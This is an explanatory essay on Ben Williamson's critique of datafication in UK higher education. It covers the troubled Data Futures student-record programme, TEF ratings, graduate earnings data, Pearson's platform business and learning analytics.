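# Ben Williamson on datafication and automation in higher education

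## Ben Williamson and the ideas behind his argument

Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, studies the systems that collect and process data about university students. He asks who builds these systems, what the builders want from them, and how the systems change teaching and management. Universities have always kept records of applications, module choices, marks and degree results. Software now adds logins to course websites, library loans, campus card swipes and answers to satisfaction surveys. Universities use these data to run themselves, and governments, regulators, newspapers and software companies use them too. Williamson writes mainly about the United Kingdom, whose national collection of student data dates from 1994, and he is critical of much of what he describes.

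### Career and works

Williamson's background is in the sociology of education policy, not computing. He worked at the University of Exeter and at Futurelab, an education technology non-profit, before becoming a lecturer at the University of Stirling. His author profile at The Conversation also credits him with leading Code Acts in Education, a publicly funded research project whose name he kept for his blog. In 2017 Sage published his book *Big Data in Education*, which covers both schools and universities. That October he gave a seminar on university data, described in the University of Southampton's *Ben Williamson Seminar* (2017), which became his first major paper on the subject.

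Williamson moved to Edinburgh in September 2018 as a Chancellor's Fellow. The University of Edinburgh's *Welcome to Ben Williamson, Chancellor's Fellow* (2018) describes his two planned lines of research, one on the systems that carry information out of schools and universities and the other on what he calls "intimate data" about students' psychological states, brain activity and genes. He is now Senior Lecturer in Digital Education at the university's Centre for Research in Digital Education. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Dr Ben Williamson*, he also edits the journal *Learning, Media and Technology* and has added the finance of educational technology to his interests.

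Five of his works on higher education matter most here:

- *The hidden architecture of higher education* (2018) studies Data Futures, a project to rebuild the national collection of student data, through the organisations, technical standards and dashboards that make it up.
- *Assembling the super-fast, ultra-smart, semi-automatic university* (May 2019) is a short essay on the analysts and machines that interpret data for university managers.
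- *Policy networks, performance metrics and platform markets* (2019) follows student data to the agencies that use them to measure universities and the companies that build products on them.
- *The datafication of teaching in Higher Education* (2020) is the editorial to a special issue, edited with Sian Bayne and Suellen Shay, on what data systems do to teaching.
- *The Automatic University* (June 2020) reviews the software that universities use, from admissions to graduate employment, and its likely effects on staff.

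The University and College Union, which represents academic and related staff, commissioned *The Automatic University*. Its Scottish branch paid £7,500 for the work, according to the University of Edinburgh's project page. The union has an interest in how automation affects its members, but the text does not simply serve that interest. Williamson declines to speculate about job losses and puts the risk of technological unemployment well below that in many manual, administrative and service occupations.

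### Why he says data systems are not neutral

Williamson's central claim in the 2019 paper is that data systems in higher education are not neutral, because "both political and business interests are encoded in their software architectures." In other words, the aims of the people who build a data system determine what it collects, compares and shows.

Suppose a national student record includes each student's entry grades but not the hours that student spent talking with a tutor. Every university can then report on entry grades, analysts can compare universities by them, and a dashboard can show the comparison to a vice-chancellor. Nobody can do the same for tutorial hours, however much they matter to learning. Someone chose what to record, probably for a good reason, but the vice-chancellor doesn't see that choice, so the comparison looks like a plain description of the universities.

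Datafication, the first part of this process, means turning activities, people and institutions into machine-readable data that someone can analyse and act on. For example, a university datafies attendance when it replaces a lecturer's paper register with a card reader that records each arrival in a database. Definitions differ over motive. Mejias and Couldry (2019), in *Datafication*, describe a quantification of human life, "very often for economic value", while Williamson, Bayne and Shay leave profit out of their definition. They add that because most people regard education as a public good, one cannot treat the collection of student data as just another case of companies harvesting personal information for sale. Their definition suits the UK better, since much of the pressure to collect student data there has come from government.

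The second concept is data infrastructure, meaning the technical systems, standards, organisations and rules through which data move. Williamson takes it from infrastructure studies, a branch of the sociology of science and technology. Two of its founders, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, examined classification schemes such as the international list of causes of death and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa, and showed how much moral and political judgement goes into work that looks clerical. The geographer Rob Kitchin applied this approach to data, and Williamson uses his definition of a data infrastructure as the "institutional, physical, and digital means for storing, sharing and consuming data". The national student record, for example, consists of databases and file formats, but also of a rule about who counts as a student, an agency with legal duties, software contracts,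 and the staff in each university who prepare the returns.

Two properties of infrastructures are important to Williamson's argument. First, they offer what the literature calls sockets, which means that once a common format exists, other people can plug in products and uses that the first builders never planned. Second, they are hard to undo. Williamson warns in the 2019 essay that the idea of a smart university is "easy to criticize, but hard to resist" once the sector runs on it.

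The claim that data are not neutral is, in one version, close to a truism. All data bear the imprint of the people who produced them, as the 2020 editorial puts it, citing Kitchin, and any competent statistician would agree. Williamson makes the stronger claim that in the UK the imprint is that of market reform and commercial growth, and that it changes how universities behave. The truism does not establish this, so he needs evidence about particular systems. His evidence consists largely of documents such as white papers, strategies, technical specifications and company announcements, which are good evidence of what a ministry or a firm intended but much weaker evidence of what lecturers and managers later did. He is often more careful on this point than his titles suggest. In the 2019 essay he concedes that the fast, smart, semi-automatic university "may be largely imaginary at present",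 and according to the 2020 editorial, datafication did not create competition or inequality in universities but reinforces and amplifies them.

### Measurement, rankings and markets

Williamson draws on two bodies of work on measurement to explain how a number could change a university. The broader is by the sociologist David Beer. In *Metric Power*, Beer (2016) uses the title phrase for the way measurement supports comparison and competition and so shapes what people value and do. Statistics about society are centuries old, but Beer argues that their use has intensified and that culture now treats measurement as desirable in itself. He ties this to neoliberalism, which he defines as the spread of competition and the market model from the economy into other parts of life. Metrics make competitors comparable, which a market requires.

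Beer's argument links measurement, circulation and possibility. In a newspaper league table, for example, the compilers reduce each university to a score and the newspaper circulates the scores. A governing body then finds it natural to adopt "rise ten places" as a goal, and work that earns no points becomes a lower priority. Williamson, Bayne and Shay also highlight the theory's claims that metrics sort people into categories, give some outcomes more authority than others, and make some people anxious and others competitive.

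This theory is hard to test because it covers so much. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, is narrower and rests on field research. It examines how media rankings of American law schools produced reactivity, the change in behaviour that follows when people or institutions know that someone is measuring them. A department reacts in this sense if it gives coursework feedback a month earlier because students are about to answer a survey question on feedback. The students may well benefit, but the survey result no longer measures quite what it did before.

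Rankings provoke especially strong reactions because they are relative. One school can rise only if another falls, so even a school that is content with its teaching has to defend its position. *Rating the rankings* (2009), an article from the same research on law schools, describes schools spending heavily to improve their numbers "regardless of the educational merit of their actions". Espeland and Sauder expanded the study into a book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), and Williamson relies on it for the point that measures alter what they are supposed to reflect. The American Association of University Professors' review, *How law school rankings change legal education*, calls the resulting picture "fairly grim".

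Law schools are an extreme case, however. A single magazine, *U.S. News & World Report*, publishes the ranking at the centre of the study, and deans and applicants watch it closely. Williamson extends the idea of reactivity to national data returns and to software that tracks students' study habits, which few applicants see. This extension is plausible where such data inform a public rating or a regulator's decision, but it is a hypothesis elsewhere.

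The last shared term, marketisation, means making universities compete in a market, with students as consumers. A school-leaver who uses the official Discover Uni website to compare two economics degrees by what their graduates earn is acting as a consumer, and this gives both universities a reason to care about the figure. *The Automatic University* also uses the word to describe how universities have become customers themselves, buying services from outside firms for tasks they once did in-house. Both kinds of market use the same data, and Williamson's account of political and commercial aims working together depends on that overlap.

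### The smarter university

The hopes that Williamson argues against also have a history, which includes a conference called Building a Smarter University, held by the State University of New York (SUNY) in New York City on 29 and 30 October 2013. More than 400 people from education, business and technology took part. Jason Lane, a senior administrator at SUNY, edited the book that followed, *Building a Smarter University* (Lane, 2014), and wrote its opening chapter with B. Alex Finsel. They started from the observation that universities do much of the leading research on big data but rarely use it to study themselves. In their view, a smarter university would use the data it already generates to improve students' learning, strengthen research, support work with its community and develop its campus.

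Nancy Zimpher, then SUNY's chancellor, explicitly compared education with business in her foreword. She noted that Amazon and Netflix use data from past customers to decide what to offer the next one, and she wanted education to make as much use of its own data. The project also included some skepticism. The book's second chapter covers legal and ethical problems, the conference had a session on "The Cautionary Side of Big Data", and the keynote speaker, Harper Reed, dismissed the "Big" in "Big Data" as a catchword.

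British organisations took up similar hopes, which Williamson traces through nearly a decade of policy documents, including a report from the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, and the English regulator's data strategy. He also points to a project on the "intelligent campus", which would combine data on courses with data on room and equipment use. In 2016 Paul Clark, who then ran the national statistics agency for universities, imagined a sector of data-driven universities in a "smart, connected environment" within ten years.

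In Lane's 2014 book, the smarter university uses its own data to run itself better, whereas in the British policy documents a regulator, the press and prospective students also use the data to make comparisons. A record of logins that helps a tutor notice a struggling student can also be added to others to produce a score for the whole course. The 2019 paper accepts that researchers have shown how data analysis could improve teaching, and it insists that this purpose exists alongside measuring performance. Williamson worries that measuring performance will distort the use of data for teaching. If staff know that logins count towards a rating, they have a reason to raise logins, whether or not anyone learns more. This worry is much weaker when only the tutor has the data.

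### The UK setting

Comparison became so important in the UK because more of the cost of university shifted to students. From 2012 universities in England could charge new undergraduates up to £9,000 a year, which the government lends to students and recovers from their later earnings. (Each UK nation runs its own higher education policy, and Scotland does not charge its own students.) Ministers reasoned that students who pay should be able to choose, and that they need information to do so. The 2011 white paper *Students at the Heart of the System* set out this programme, and a second in 2016, *Success as a Knowledge Economy*, added plans for a new regulator and official ratings of teaching. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 gave the regulator its legal powers and made it easier for more private providers to enter the sector.

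Supporters of the reforms could fairly say that an eighteen-year-old about to take on a large debt deserves better evidence than a prospectus. Williamson's reply is that the reforms did more than inform a choice, since they also taught universities to see themselves as rivals. His account of how they did so involves four organisations and two exercises in measurement:

- The Office for Students (OfS) has regulated universities in England since 2018, with a brief to promote competition and student choice.
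- The Higher Education Statistics Agency (HESA) collected official data on students, staff and finances across the UK until it merged into Jisc in 2022.
- Jisc is the not-for-profit agency that supplies universities with shared digital services, and it now does HESA's work too.
- The Quality Assurance Agency (QAA) checks academic standards and quality, a role it held for the OfS in England until 2023 and keeps in Scotland.
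- The Teaching Excellence Framework (TEF) is the official scheme that rates universities on their teaching, with gold, silver and bronze awards.
- The National Student Survey (NSS) asks final-year undergraduates each year what they think of their courses, and its results feed both the TEF and the newspaper league tables.

The old data could not support any of this. Universities sent in their student records once a year, after the year had ended, and reported many of the same facts separately to other bodies. The 2011 white paper therefore called for a quicker system with less duplication. HESA took on the task and began Data Futures in 2016.

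## The UK student data system: what was planned and what was delivered

Under Data Futures, universities would report on their students during the academic year instead of once after it ended, a change known as in-year collection. They would use a common format and send the data to a single collector, which would share it with everyone else entitled to it. HESA expected to have this running by 2020. Universities now use the new format, but they still report once a year.

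Williamson wrote his 2018 paper while HESA was still designing the system, so nobody could yet observe it in use. He relied only on documents. He used what the project published in its first 18 months, including web pages, slides, press releases and a specification for suppliers. He also used the government papers and consultants' reports that led up to the project, and the websites of partner organisations. He presents the paper as an initial analysis and the start of a longer study.

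From these documents he draws three claims:

- A network of ministries, public agencies, consultancies, think tanks and software firms is building the system, and their aims for the sector end up in its technical design.
- Data standards, the agreed rules for recording and formatting information, act as hidden rules about what universities report and therefore about what others can know of them.
- Dashboards, the screens of charts that summarise the data, shape how the public, ministers and universities' own managers judge performance, and prompt them to act on it.

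Together these make Data Futures, in his phrase, a "hidden architecture" for market reform.

### The official case for a new system

The official reasons were mostly administrative. According to David Kernohan, deputy editor of the higher education website Wonkhe, an inventory listed 97 organisations that collected data from universities through 520 different returns. Many of these organisations wanted the same facts but defined them differently and asked for them at different times. The data were also late. A student who dropped out in November 2016 would not appear in the national student record until the autumn 2017 return.

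HESA's software was ageing too. The Office for Students' *Data Futures* (2020), a paper for the regulator's board, describes universities queueing to have their files processed and then again for manual checks, with waits of up to a day at busy times. The record dated from the 1990s and assumed that most students took structured courses from September to June. English universities returned 151 million items of data through it for 2018/19.

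After the 2011 white paper, the consultancy Deloitte wrote the first proposal for a redesign, published in 2013. The Higher Education Data and Information Improvement Programme (HEDIIP), which HESA hosted but a separate board oversaw, continued the work until 2016. HEDIIP's staff worked on subject codes, student identifiers and shared definitions, and another consultancy, KPMG, drew up a blueprint for the whole system. Data professionals liked HEDIIP, which Kernohan calls "almost universally loved", crediting its careful search for consensus. So at this stage the people who prepare the returns wanted reform as much as ministers did.

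### A student record in the planned system

A university enters each student in its student records system, which is usually a commercial package that it has customised heavily. It needs some of the details, such as the student's modules, for its own work, and collects others for the national record. According to PwC's *Data Futures* (2025), an independent review of the project, a university submits up to 202 data points per student, several of which exist only because funders and regulators want them. HESA settles the list with the funders and regulators of the four UK nations, whom it calls its statutory customers. Williamson considers the choice of data political because it determines which parts of a university outsiders can see.

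The university then has to fit the student into the common definitions, for example by deciding which year of study she is in when her year begins in January. HEDIIP drafted a shared data language to settle such questions, and KPMG recommended that a governing body based at HESA maintain it. The official aim was to make reporting more efficient and published information more comparable. Williamson, following Bowker, argues that standards also regulate people's working habits. Unusual calendars still cause problems. In March 2026 IHE (2026), which represents independent providers, asked HESA for worked examples covering January and April starts and degrees that run without a break.

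The best evidence for Williamson's claim about standards came two years after his paper, in a 2020 board paper from the Office for Students. The regulator explained that the new data model, which sets out what universities report and how the items fit together, would merge two older models into one "fit for OfS regulation". An earlier version had become too complex by trying to meet every user's needs, so the regulator's core uses would now come first, and professional bodies and other users would have to wait. This supports the view that a standard reflects the priorities of whoever controls it. Here, though, the priority was regulation, which includes checking quality and the use of public money as well as promoting competition.

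The university sends the student's record to a central platform. In KPMG's blueprint, HESA would be the only collector and other bodies would draw on its data warehouse, so the university would report each student once. One early diagram showed up to seven submissions a year. HESA chose Civica, which also supplies software to local government, health care and public safety bodies, to build the collection system. Williamson describes HESA as a "centre of calculation", the sociologist Bruno Latour's term for a place that gathers information from many distant sites and can therefore influence them. He also borrows "extrastatecraft" from Keller Easterling, who writes on the politics of infrastructure, to describe how consultancies and technology companies share in governing when they design and build such systems.

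This part of the argument gives the contractors too much weight. HESA replaced Civica in 2020, while the statutory customers still decided what to collect and how often, and repeatedly changed their minds. Deloitte and KPMG had more influence, since the single warehouse was central to KPMG's blueprint, but both firms were responding to a request ministers had already made.

HESA planned to present the data through Heidi Plus, its analysis service, which runs on the commercial package Tableau. Subscribing universities can build charts by dragging and dropping, and can choose a group of competitors to compare themselves with. Joint HESA and Jisc teams, working with university staff, also built ready-made dashboards. By this point the nursing student is counted in a percentage, perhaps the share of entrants who continue into a second year, and someone has chosen which percentage to show and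 which universities to compare. Williamson calls this governing by dashboard, an idea he takes from Jamie Bartlett and Nathaniel Tkacz's work on dashboards in government. They argue that people attend more closely to whatever a dashboard displays, and that its clean appearance can hide how unreliable the data are.

The last to use the record are the regulator (the Office for Students), which monitors universities with it, university managers, who plan with it, and the press. In January 2018 HESA agreed with *The Guardian* and *The Times* to present their league tables as dashboards in Heidi Plus. HESA told universities that they could quickly compare competitors and see the "highest climbers" and the biggest "fallers". This is the paper's most persuasive evidence about markets, because the official statistics agency itself was promoting comparison by rank.

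### From the pause to the first collection

HESA began testing in January 2018 with a small group of universities, which grew to 14. At a conference that November, staff who compile student records put 249 notes about their concerns on a wall. In March 2019 HESA's board paused the programme because of technical problems and doubts about whether software suppliers and universities would be ready. Some universities had already adapted their systems to a data model that HESA then changed substantially. The Office for Students suspended its grant that September. In March 2020 Jisc replaced Civica as technical partner, just as the first Covid-19 lockdown made software developers harder to recruit. HESA merged into Jisc in October 2022.

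Ministers had second thoughts as well. In September 2020 the Department for Education warned that moving from annual to termly returns could add a significant burden, although reducing the burden had been one of the reasons for the project. The Office for Students reviewed the matter for two years, and in the meantime the partners decided to launch the new model with annual returns. The date for in-year collection kept moving:

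| Date of plan | First in-year collection |
|---|---|
| Original plan | 2019/20 |
| March 2019 | 2021/22 |
| September 2020 | 2023/24 |
| May 2022 | 2024/25 |
| March 2024 | 2026/27 at the earliest |
| September 2024 | Not 2026/27; no new date |
| June 2026 | Winter 2028 |

The UK's funding bodies awarded £7.4 million for the original project. In 2020 the Office for Students estimated that the rebuilt version would cost £15.65 million from January 2020 onwards, including contingency. About £4.6 million of that would come from universities' subscriptions to HESA. The Office for Students' *Data Futures* (2021) limited grants between September 2020 and October 2023 to £9.8 million, which is part of the £15.65 million estimate. None of these figures is a final total, and none includes the staff time that universities spent.

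The new platform opened on 31 March 2023 to collect data for 2022/23. During the collection period Jisc published eight sets of changes to the specification. One university told PwC that it had 250,000 errors to fix in early summer, compared with 10,000 a year before. Its staff could not easily tell whether an error came from their own data, their supplier's software or a faulty rule on Jisc's platform. Jisc and the regulators moved the final deadline from October to 22 November, by which time 171 institutions (58%) had submitted a valid return. Another 55 did so by 6 December and 70 more by 12 January 2024, and 30 were still making corrections in April. People worked weekends and gave up summer holidays, and several universities said staff had fallen ill, retired early or left.

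PwC concluded that the programme had not fully achieved the "substantial majority" of its original outcomes. At least 15 of the programme's 30 listed benefits had not materialised, including better-informed choice, the only one listed for students. PwC did recognise that Jisc had delivered a working platform, replaced two separate student returns with one and largely completed the reduced plan that the funders had agreed in 2020.

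Part of the failure was an example of the reactivity that Espeland and Sauder found in law schools. Jisc's survey of universities' readiness carried a warning that those reporting problems were likely to face extra monitoring. Many universities, especially in England, overstated how ready they were, and at some, senior managers overruled more negative answers drafted by their data teams. The regulator's power to penalise universities that reported problems helped to hide the state of its own data project. When the Higher Education Strategic Planners Association (HESPA) asked similar questions anonymously, it found significant concern.

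### The second attempt at in-year collection

The annual return has since become more reliable. A few universities still struggled in the second year, but HESA's *Higher Education Student Statistics* (2026), the release for the third year, reports "increased confidence in data quality". The Office for Students' *Data Futures programme* (2024), a web page last updated in January 2026, states that the programme ended in 2024 with its ambitions partially achieved.

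In-year collection is still planned, although the programme has ended. When PwC's review came out in January 2025, the four nations' funders and regulators announced that they would go ahead with in-year collection, although PwC had advised them to weigh the costs and benefits first. A separate programme began that year. The Office for Students set out the timetable in *In-year student data collection* (2026), a letter sent to the head of every English university in June 2026. Jisc would publish the data model in July, testing would start in autumn 2027 and the first full in-year collection would follow in winter 2028. The data model seems to have appeared on time. According to HESPA (2026), HESA published its Notification of Changes for the 2028/29 collection on 30 July. If the regulators do not revise their requirements again, this leaves time for the 18 months without further changes that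 PwC recommended.

The new plan is more modest than the old one. Welsh universities, for example, will report once during the year and once at the end. Their regulator, Medr, has set aside just over £600,000 for 2026/27 to help pay for the work, including £65,000 for each university (*In-year HESA student record data collection*, 2026). It did so partly because data staff had warned about the strain on them.

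### What the delays mean for Williamson's argument

In his May 2019 essay Williamson wrote that the smart university "is already being built and operationalized", and he gave 2020 as the estimated launch date for Data Futures. HESA's board had abandoned that date two months earlier. *The Automatic University*, published in June 2020 but drafted before Covid-19, still used it. Research based on plans and publicity is prone to this error, because organisations announce launches more eagerly than delays. Reports to the programme's own board described progress as "cautiously on track", and board members told PwC that even they often could not work out how far the project had got.

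Williamson did qualify his claims. In the same essay he calls the smart university "not inevitable", and in the 2018 paper he notes that infrastructures change slowly and through negotiation. But the delays are evidence against the speed and power he attributes to the system. He wrote of data flowing in real time, but seven years later national student data still arrive annually. The attempt to standardise about 300 institutions also ran into old software, local customisation and students who did not fit the categories.

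The new standard also may not have changed how universities run themselves. David Ealey, commenting on one of Kernohan's articles, described universities keeping the Data Futures record in separate tables and correcting it there by hand to get the return accepted. If so, the data a university reports about a student can come to differ from its everyday records. Another commenter argued almost the reverse, that managers have come to depend on the checked and enriched data that HESA sends back. Two reader comments are not enough to establish how common either practice is, which one could find out only inside universities.

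The delays do not undermine Williamson's account of what the builders wanted. The programme's listed benefits included earlier data for marketing, recruitment, benchmarking and the Teaching Excellence Framework. Comparison remains one of the main selling points after a failed launch, a change of contractor and a new programme. In its 2026 letter, the Office for Students promises universities that they will be able to "benchmark your performance against comparable providers during the academic year".

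The claim that market reform explains the whole system is harder to defend. Scotland does not charge its own students tuition fees, yet its funding council has planned to use in-year data for funding and other purposes. Medr wants the data to spot financial trouble early, allocate funding and make fewer separate requests. Kernohan also points out that HESA collected student data at several points in the year between 1994 and 2001, long before the 2011 reforms. Governments with different policies can want the same data, so the case for a market purpose has to rest on how people use the data, as in the league-table agreement.

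Those uses were possible without Data Futures. Heidi Plus already offered comparisons with competitors in 2018, using the old annual record. The Office for Students also used the troubled 2022/23 collection for a set of dashboards, which it published on 25 July 2024, two weeks before the official UK statistics were due, according to HESA's *Note on the timing of Student data publication* (2024). The failure of Data Futures therefore does not refute Williamson's claim about dashboards, although he tied the claim to that system. However, his documents cannot show whether a vice-chancellor ever closed a course or moved money because of a dashboard. PwC, which was asked to examine the programme's delivery, did not investigate that either.

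## How student data become performance measures and products

Dashboards and league tables use only part of what universities and governments know about students. Williamson's 2019 paper also covers logins, library use, online reviews, tax records and the data that companies gather when they run courses. Williamson argues that the systems handling these data "face two ways at once": they can help students through quicker feedback, more individual teaching and better information about courses, but they also supply figures for ranking courses and universities.

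Students can use Jisc's app Study Goal to look at their own study activity and set targets, much as they would with a fitness app. The app also encourages them to compare themselves with their classmates, and a university can use it to monitor who attends lectures.

Williamson accepts that student data can improve teaching, but he argues that politics favours using it to measure performance, because ministers and the regulator want figures they can compare. He cites SHEILA, a European project on learning analytics, which found that students and teachers hoped for better teaching while university leaders stressed better performance. He wants the people who build these systems to work with policymakers on rules against using student data narrowly, as performance scores, but he doesn't ask universities to stop collecting it.

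### Four proposed measures

Nobody can count good teaching directly, so a performance measure has to count something else in its place. Williamson's main cases use four kinds of data:

| Data | What they record | What they stand in for | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning analytics | Logins, library use, submitted work | Involvement in the course, and so good teaching | Study that leaves no digital trace |
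| Online reviews | Opinions of students who choose to post | The quality of a university | The views of everyone else |
| Learning gain | Change between the start and end of a degree | What the university taught | Whatever the test leaves out |
| Earnings records | Pay and employment after graduation | The value of a course | Any benefit that doesn't raise pay |

A 2017 report by the Higher Education Policy Institute and Jisc suggested that engagement data from learning analytics "could become part of an institutional submission for the TEF". Jisc's chief executive co-wrote the report, and a year later Jisc launched a national learning analytics service, so a supplier was helping to suggest an official use for its own product. But a submission is the written case that a university makes for itself. Universities would have chosen whether to include such data, which is very different from being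 ranked nationally by logins. The official indicators in the 2023 TEF were NSS results and the proportions of students who stayed on, finished, and progressed to suitable work or further study.

In 2018 the QAA published a study of more than 200,000 student reviews from Facebook, Whatuni and StudentCrowd. The researchers turned the reviews into a near-real-time "collective-judgment score" for each university, which agreed strongly with TEF and NSS results. They suggested universities could use the score to find problems between annual surveys. The agreement makes the score more credible, but it also means the score adds little except speed and probably shares some of the NSS's faults. Williamson concluded that social media comments had "become legitimate performance data for rating universities". This was premature, since the 2023 TEF still took its indicators of student opinion from the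 NSS.

Learning gain addresses a real problem with judging universities by degree results, which favour those that admit the best-qualified students. The Office for Students ran pilot projects, some of which fed their results into learning analytics systems. It also used linked government records to build a substitute measure, HELGA, for comparing universities. Williamson saw this as learning analytics becoming a tool of government. He also quotes the researchers Evans, Kandiko Howson and Forsythe, who warned that policymakers were treating learning gain as a "policy panacea". The 2023 TEF had no common measure of learning gain, which would have had to compare students' progress in subjects as different as nursing and history. Instead, the regulator asked each university to define the gains it wanted for its students and to supply its own evidence.

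### Earnings records and the apps built on them

The fourth source, the Longitudinal Education Outcomes dataset (LEO), has lasted better. It links education records with government records of tax, employment and benefits, so officials can calculate what a university's graduates in a given subject earn several years later. Williamson (2018), in *Student data systems and GovTech apps will increase competition and performance measurement*, expected LEO to be used in a new TEF that would rank degree courses and in apps that would let applicants compare courses as shoppers compare prices.

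The government dropped its plan for subject-level TEF ratings in January 2021, but courses have still been ranked by graduate earnings. In June 2026 the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an economic research institute, estimated that graduates end up about £100,000 better off than their peers without degrees but that a quarter see a negative return, according to Times Higher Education's *University graduates £100K better off than peers without degrees* (2026). Within a day, and without needing an official rating or a special app, a journalist at the student news site The Tab had ranked courses by lifetime return, with medicine at £408,000 and performing arts at minus £43,000 (Knowles, *Ranked*, 2026).

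The statistics have become fairer. Raw salary figures favour courses that admit people who would have earned well anyway. The Department for Education now compares graduates with non-graduates who had similar results in GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Times Higher Education's *Graduates out-earn peers with same GCSEs but no degree* (2026) reports that graduates as a whole still earn more, but men who studied philosophy and history earn less than comparable non-graduates. The comparison still measures only pay, however. A history graduate who chooses a badly paid museum job lowers the figure for history, even if she is happy with her choice.

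Ministers also wanted applicants to use LEO directly. In June 2018 the universities minister, Sam Gyimah, launched a competition to create "a MoneySuperMarket for students", a reference to the price-comparison website. Five companies received about £25,000 each for prototypes, and two of them then shared almost £300,000 to finish their apps. Both apps had to use LEO earnings data (Contracts Finder, 2019).

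Williamson objected that such apps encourage applicants to treat a degree as an investment and themselves as "human capital". Leo Evans, whose company The Profs was one of the two winners, shared some of this unease. In Times Higher Education's *Government bill for student choice apps rises to £425K* (2018), he spoke of a "morbid fascination" with earnings. Players of his game also tried to achieve happiness and a good work-life balance, and could skip university.

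In *Winners announced for new student apps* (2018), the government promised that "hundreds of thousands of students" would benefit from two apps, ThinkUni and TheWayUp!. Test versions opened to the public on 2 April 2019 (government announcement, *New online apps launched to transform careers advice for students*, 2019). The development contract had ended more than two weeks earlier, so it paid for building the apps but not for updating them.

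Williamson expected apps like these to multiply, and cited Gyimah's remark that there was "clearly a market opportunity", but the government subsidy suggests otherwise. Gordon McKenzie, then chief executive of GuildHE, which represents smaller and specialist institutions, told Times Higher Education that if the free data were useful, companies would normally find ways to use them without £300,000 from the government. He thought applicants already had plenty of information but lacked impartial advice.

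### Pearson and the market for platforms

The commercial half of Williamson's argument concerns what companies sell to universities and what they learn from doing so. His main case is Pearson, the British education company, which he studied through the documents it produced between 2012 and 2019. In Williamson (2020), in *Making markets through digital platforms*, he builds on work by Janja Komljenovic and Susan Robertson, who argue that markets in higher education don't simply follow from free-market ideas. Someone has to design the products, set prices and persuade universities to buy. (Williamson later wrote with Komljenovic about investors in education technology.)

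Pearson's main product for universities was online programme management. The company helped pay to create online degrees, recruited students and provided the platform. In return, companies in this business took around 50–60% of the fees, or £5,000 to £6,000 on a £10,000 master's degree. Many universities signed ten-year contracts, and Pearson reported 57 institutional customers in 2018.

Pearson used performance measures to sell the service, telling universities in its marketing that it would "improve your rankings". The clearest link between the two halves of Williamson's argument is that once governments and newspapers rank universities, a company can sell those universities help raising their rankings.

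Pearson also announced a Global Learning Platform in 2019. Students would subscribe to digital materials instead of buying textbooks, and the company's technology chief compared the plan with Netflix, Spotify and Amazon. Pearson had commissioned a survey of 11,000 people in 19 countries and used it to argue that young people wanted to learn this way. It opened a subscription service, Pearson+, in 2021.

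A company that runs such a platform can see which exercises students repeat and where they give up. It can use this knowledge to improve the product it sells to other universities, although the first university's students and staff generated the data. In *Digitalisation and datafication*, a chapter of their 2021 report for Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, Williamson and Anna Hogan describe how universities buy tools to measure themselves and companies use the resulting data to refine what they sell. They warn that the shift to online teaching during Covid-19 could make both practices permanent.

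Williamson has stronger evidence for how Pearson earned fees than for how it used student data. Pearson earned its share of tuition by recruiting and supporting students, and most of what he writes about its use of student data concerns what its platforms would make possible. He also notes that Michael Barber, Pearson's chief education adviser from 2012, became chair of the Office for Students in 2017. This suggests that the company and the regulator shared an outlook, but he doesn't identify a decision that benefited Pearson as a result.

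He also overestimated Pearson. *How the global edu-business Pearson is making higher education markets* (Williamson, 2019) described the company as "reshaping the very purposes and practices of universities internationally". By 2022 its online degree business was losing students and was about to lose Arizona State University, one of its biggest clients, as Higher Ed Dive reported. In March 2023 Pearson agreed to sell the business to the private equity firm Regent for 27.5% of the business's adjusted earnings over six years. Pearson apparently received no payment up front, according to On EdTech's *Pearson sells its OPM business*, which gives little sign that anyone considered the student data very valuable.

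Williamson's warning that universities would become dependent on private platforms has held up better. The University of Sussex began a ten-year partnership with Pearson in 2018 and developed nine online master's courses. When Pearson sold the business, the contract passed to the renamed company, Boundless Learning. The university's procurement notice, *Online Distance Learning* (2025), sets out plans for another ten-year contract, from 2027 to 2037. Sussex is free to choose a different company, but it still plans to rely on one. Other universities are joining this market. Goldsmiths' *New partnership expands access to flexible online learning* describes five online programmes with the company Risepoint that were due to start in summer 2026.

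### The case for outcome data

Defenders of outcome data can argue that if a quarter of graduates lose money by going to university, applicants have good reason to ask which courses carry that risk. When ministers launched the apps, they emphasised disadvantaged students, whose parents may be less able to advise them. In *Why has the OfS downgraded graduate outcomes?*, Isherwood accepts that career outcomes are hard to measure but argues that they remain central to value for money and informed choice. These arguments don't establish that applicants consult the figures or choose better when they do, and the government's "hundreds of thousands" was a forecast.

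The case for protecting students from poor courses is stronger because it doesn't depend on applicants reading anything. A regulator can act on the data directly, and the Office for Students plans to do so by merging the TEF with its rules on minimum student outcomes, known as B3. McVitty's *OfS begins second round of consultation on future TEF quality assessments* (2026) says the new assessments would begin in 2027–28. The regulator has dropped the overall rating but will limit growth at bronze providers with three-year caps on student numbers, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS green-lights three-year student caps for TEF poor performers* (2026).

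Supporters say this tougher approach is needed because of problems with franchising, in which one institution teaches courses on behalf of another. Others doubt that it will change much for students, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Toughened up’ TEF will ‘further fragment divided sector’* (2026). Critics in Times Higher Education's *Revised TEF ‘unfairly penalises smaller institutions’* (2026) also fear that the regulator relies too heavily on data to judge students' experience. Small numbers are a problem because two withdrawals from a course of 20 students change the drop-out rate by ten percentage points.

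The new TEF supports Williamson's view that performance measures would gain power over universities, but it fits less well with his emphasis on markets, because a cap on student numbers restricts competition. An applicant who has read the ratings and still wants to attend a bronze university may find that it has no places left.

### Evidence that universities react

According to Williamson's 2019 paper, the data system produces reactivity "in the same way as other forms of HE ranking". Unlike Espeland and Sauder, he had no field research to support such a claim. The most concrete consequence he reports is that in 2019 the Office for Students placed 55% of English providers under enhanced monitoring and made them produce more data. This added to their work, but it is not evidence about their teaching.

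The false assurances that many universities gave about their readiness for Data Futures are better British evidence, although they concerned a computer system and not the quality of courses. Under the new TEF, a bronze rating could cost a university fee income, so students may hesitate to criticise a course if their criticism could hurt their own university. Dickinson (2026), in *Who would dare to tell the truth about the TEF?*, imagines a students' union officer at a struggling institution who finds that telling the truth is the worst option. The first real test of whether students hold back will come after the new assessments begin.

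## Learning analytics, automated decisions and teaching

Universities score individual students as well as courses. They score students using learning analytics, the collection and analysis of data about learners to understand and improve learning and its setting. In *The Automatic University*, his 2020 review for the University and College Union, Williamson describes such scores as part of a wider move towards automated management, his term for software taking part in running a university, including decisions that staff used to make. Universities that use the scores say this helps tutors reach students who are about to drop out.

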